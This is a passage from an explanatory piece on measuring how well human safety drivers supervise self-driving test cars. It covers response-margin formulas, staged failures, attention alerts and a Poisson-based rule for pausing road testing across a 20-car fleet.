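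They also don't show how well the monitors supervised. To judge that, an investigator would have to know when each monitor could first have seen the problem, when the monitor acted, and whether the available control could still have prevented the crash. A monitor can't stop a pickup truck from rolling into a stationary test car, but might keep a moving test car from hitting a fence.

#### Why driverless results don't carry over

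Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. This is good evidence about those cars, and the researchers apply the finding only to them.

Waymo's driverless record can't be evidence that supervision works, because nobody was supervising those cars. The record also covers a selected group of cars, because Waymo removes the driver only after months of testing in a city. Supervised cars may be running new software or driving in a new place. A company with a poor prototype therefore can't use the record to show that its own testing is safe, and Waymo can't use it to estimate how often its test drivers would miss a failure in Tokyo.

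A low crash rate in a supervised fleet also does not show that it is safe to remove the drivers. Removing them would be reasonable if the system is good, but dangerous if they have been preventing crashes that a bad system would have caused.

### Four measures of supervision

Since neither disengagements nor crashes measure supervision well, a company needs records that do.

| Measure | What a rise may mean | How it can mislead |
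|---|---|---|
| Late or missing responses in the logs | Drivers notice too late, or wait too long | Depends on what the replay software can detect |
| Missed staged failures | Drivers have come to rely on the car | Drivers may learn to expect the test |
| Accidental disengagements per 1,000 miles | The wheel or a pedal is too sensitive | Drivers may hide a mistake by calling it deliberate |
| Attention alerts per hour | Drivers are tired or distracted | A new camera setting can change the count |

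**Late responses.** After each shift, software replays the log and calculates how much time the driver had left when he or she began to brake. If *d* is the distance to the hazard, *v* the speed and *a* the rate of hard braking, the spare time before a stationary hazard is

(*d* − *v*² / 2*a*) / *v*

If the driver of a car at 40 mph begins to brake 30 metres from a stationary object, the car stops with seven metres to spare, so the driver could have braked 0.4 seconds later and still stopped in time. The company might classify braking as late if the margin is below half a second. If the driver steered instead, the software has to calculate the last moment at which the same steering would have avoided the object.

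This still leaves out failures that nobody responded to. To find them, the company can replay a random sample of uneventful miles with slower, more thorough software, which can use later images to identify objects the car overlooked. If reviewers check 5% of the miles and find two dangerous failures that the driver didn't respond to, the best estimate for the whole fleet is 40. The true number could be anywhere from about five to 140, but a larger sample would narrow that range.

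**Missed staged failures.** After every major release, the company stages one unexpected failure for each driver on a track or in a simulator. If the group starts missing more of these failures, the company should shorten drivers' turns at supervising or change the interface before blaming individuals.

For each accidental disengagement, the log should show how long the car travelled with neither the driver nor the system steering. Ten accidental disengagements that drivers correct at once are less worrying than one that a driver fails to notice for three seconds. Comparing the number of accidental disengagements before and after a change to the steering threshold shows whether the new setting suits drivers on real roads.

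The company should plot attention alerts by hour of the shift. A rise in the second hour is a reason for shorter turns, while a high rate from the start may come from a badly placed screen. A fall to zero can mean that the camera has stopped working. Before setting off, each driver can check that the alarm sounds by looking down at their lap for four seconds.

### A stopping rule for a fleet of 20 cars

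Suppose 20 cars each drive 100 miles a day for 20 days a month, or 40,000 miles a month. The company's safety argument allows one late or missing response to a dangerous failure every 20,000 miles, which is an average of two a month. Some months will have more by chance.

The company decides to pause all road testing as soon as it finds the sixth such response in a calendar month. If the events occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives the chance that a month will trigger the pause:

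| True rate of late or missing responses | Expected per month | Chance of a pause that month |
|---|---|---|
| One every 20,000 miles, as claimed | 2 | 2% |
| One every 10,000 miles | 4 | 21% |
| One every 5,000 miles | 8 | 81% |

Pausing at the fifth response would catch problems sooner, but a fleet performing exactly as claimed would have a 48% chance of at least one needless pause in a year. Pausing at the sixth lowers that chance to 18%. A company that can't tolerate the slower reaction of waiting for a sixth response should pause at the fifth and accept the extra pauses.

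Six late responses are too many to wait for if one of them reveals a serious defect. The company therefore also stops immediately after any of these:

- An override control doesn't work, or works too slowly. Every car with the same equipment stops.
- A car hits someone or something that its driver should have been able to avoid. The whole fleet stops.
- The ADS fails dangerously in a way that the safety argument had ruled out. Every car with that software stops.
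- A driver falls asleep and the cabin alarm doesn't wake him or her. That car stops at once, and the others stay parked until the company has checked their alarms.

The monthly count works only if reviewers keep up with the logs. If they are a month behind, the fleet can drive another 40,000 miles before anyone knows it should have stopped. Reviewers also shouldn't know how close the count is to six, because they might then judge a borderline case more leniently. The person who orders the pause should not be responsible for the testing schedule.

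Restarting road tests requires different evidence from stopping them. If drivers responded late because a new display hid the planned path, the company should fix the display and repeat the staged failure with drivers who haven't experienced it. By the rule for zero observed misses, all 59 drivers in a test would have to respond in time to show a miss rate below 5%. The company can't get this reassurance quickly from road driving, because it would take about 60,000 miles without a late response to show that the rate was back below one per 20,000 miles. It should cover those miles with fewer cars, at lower speeds and with a second person in each car.
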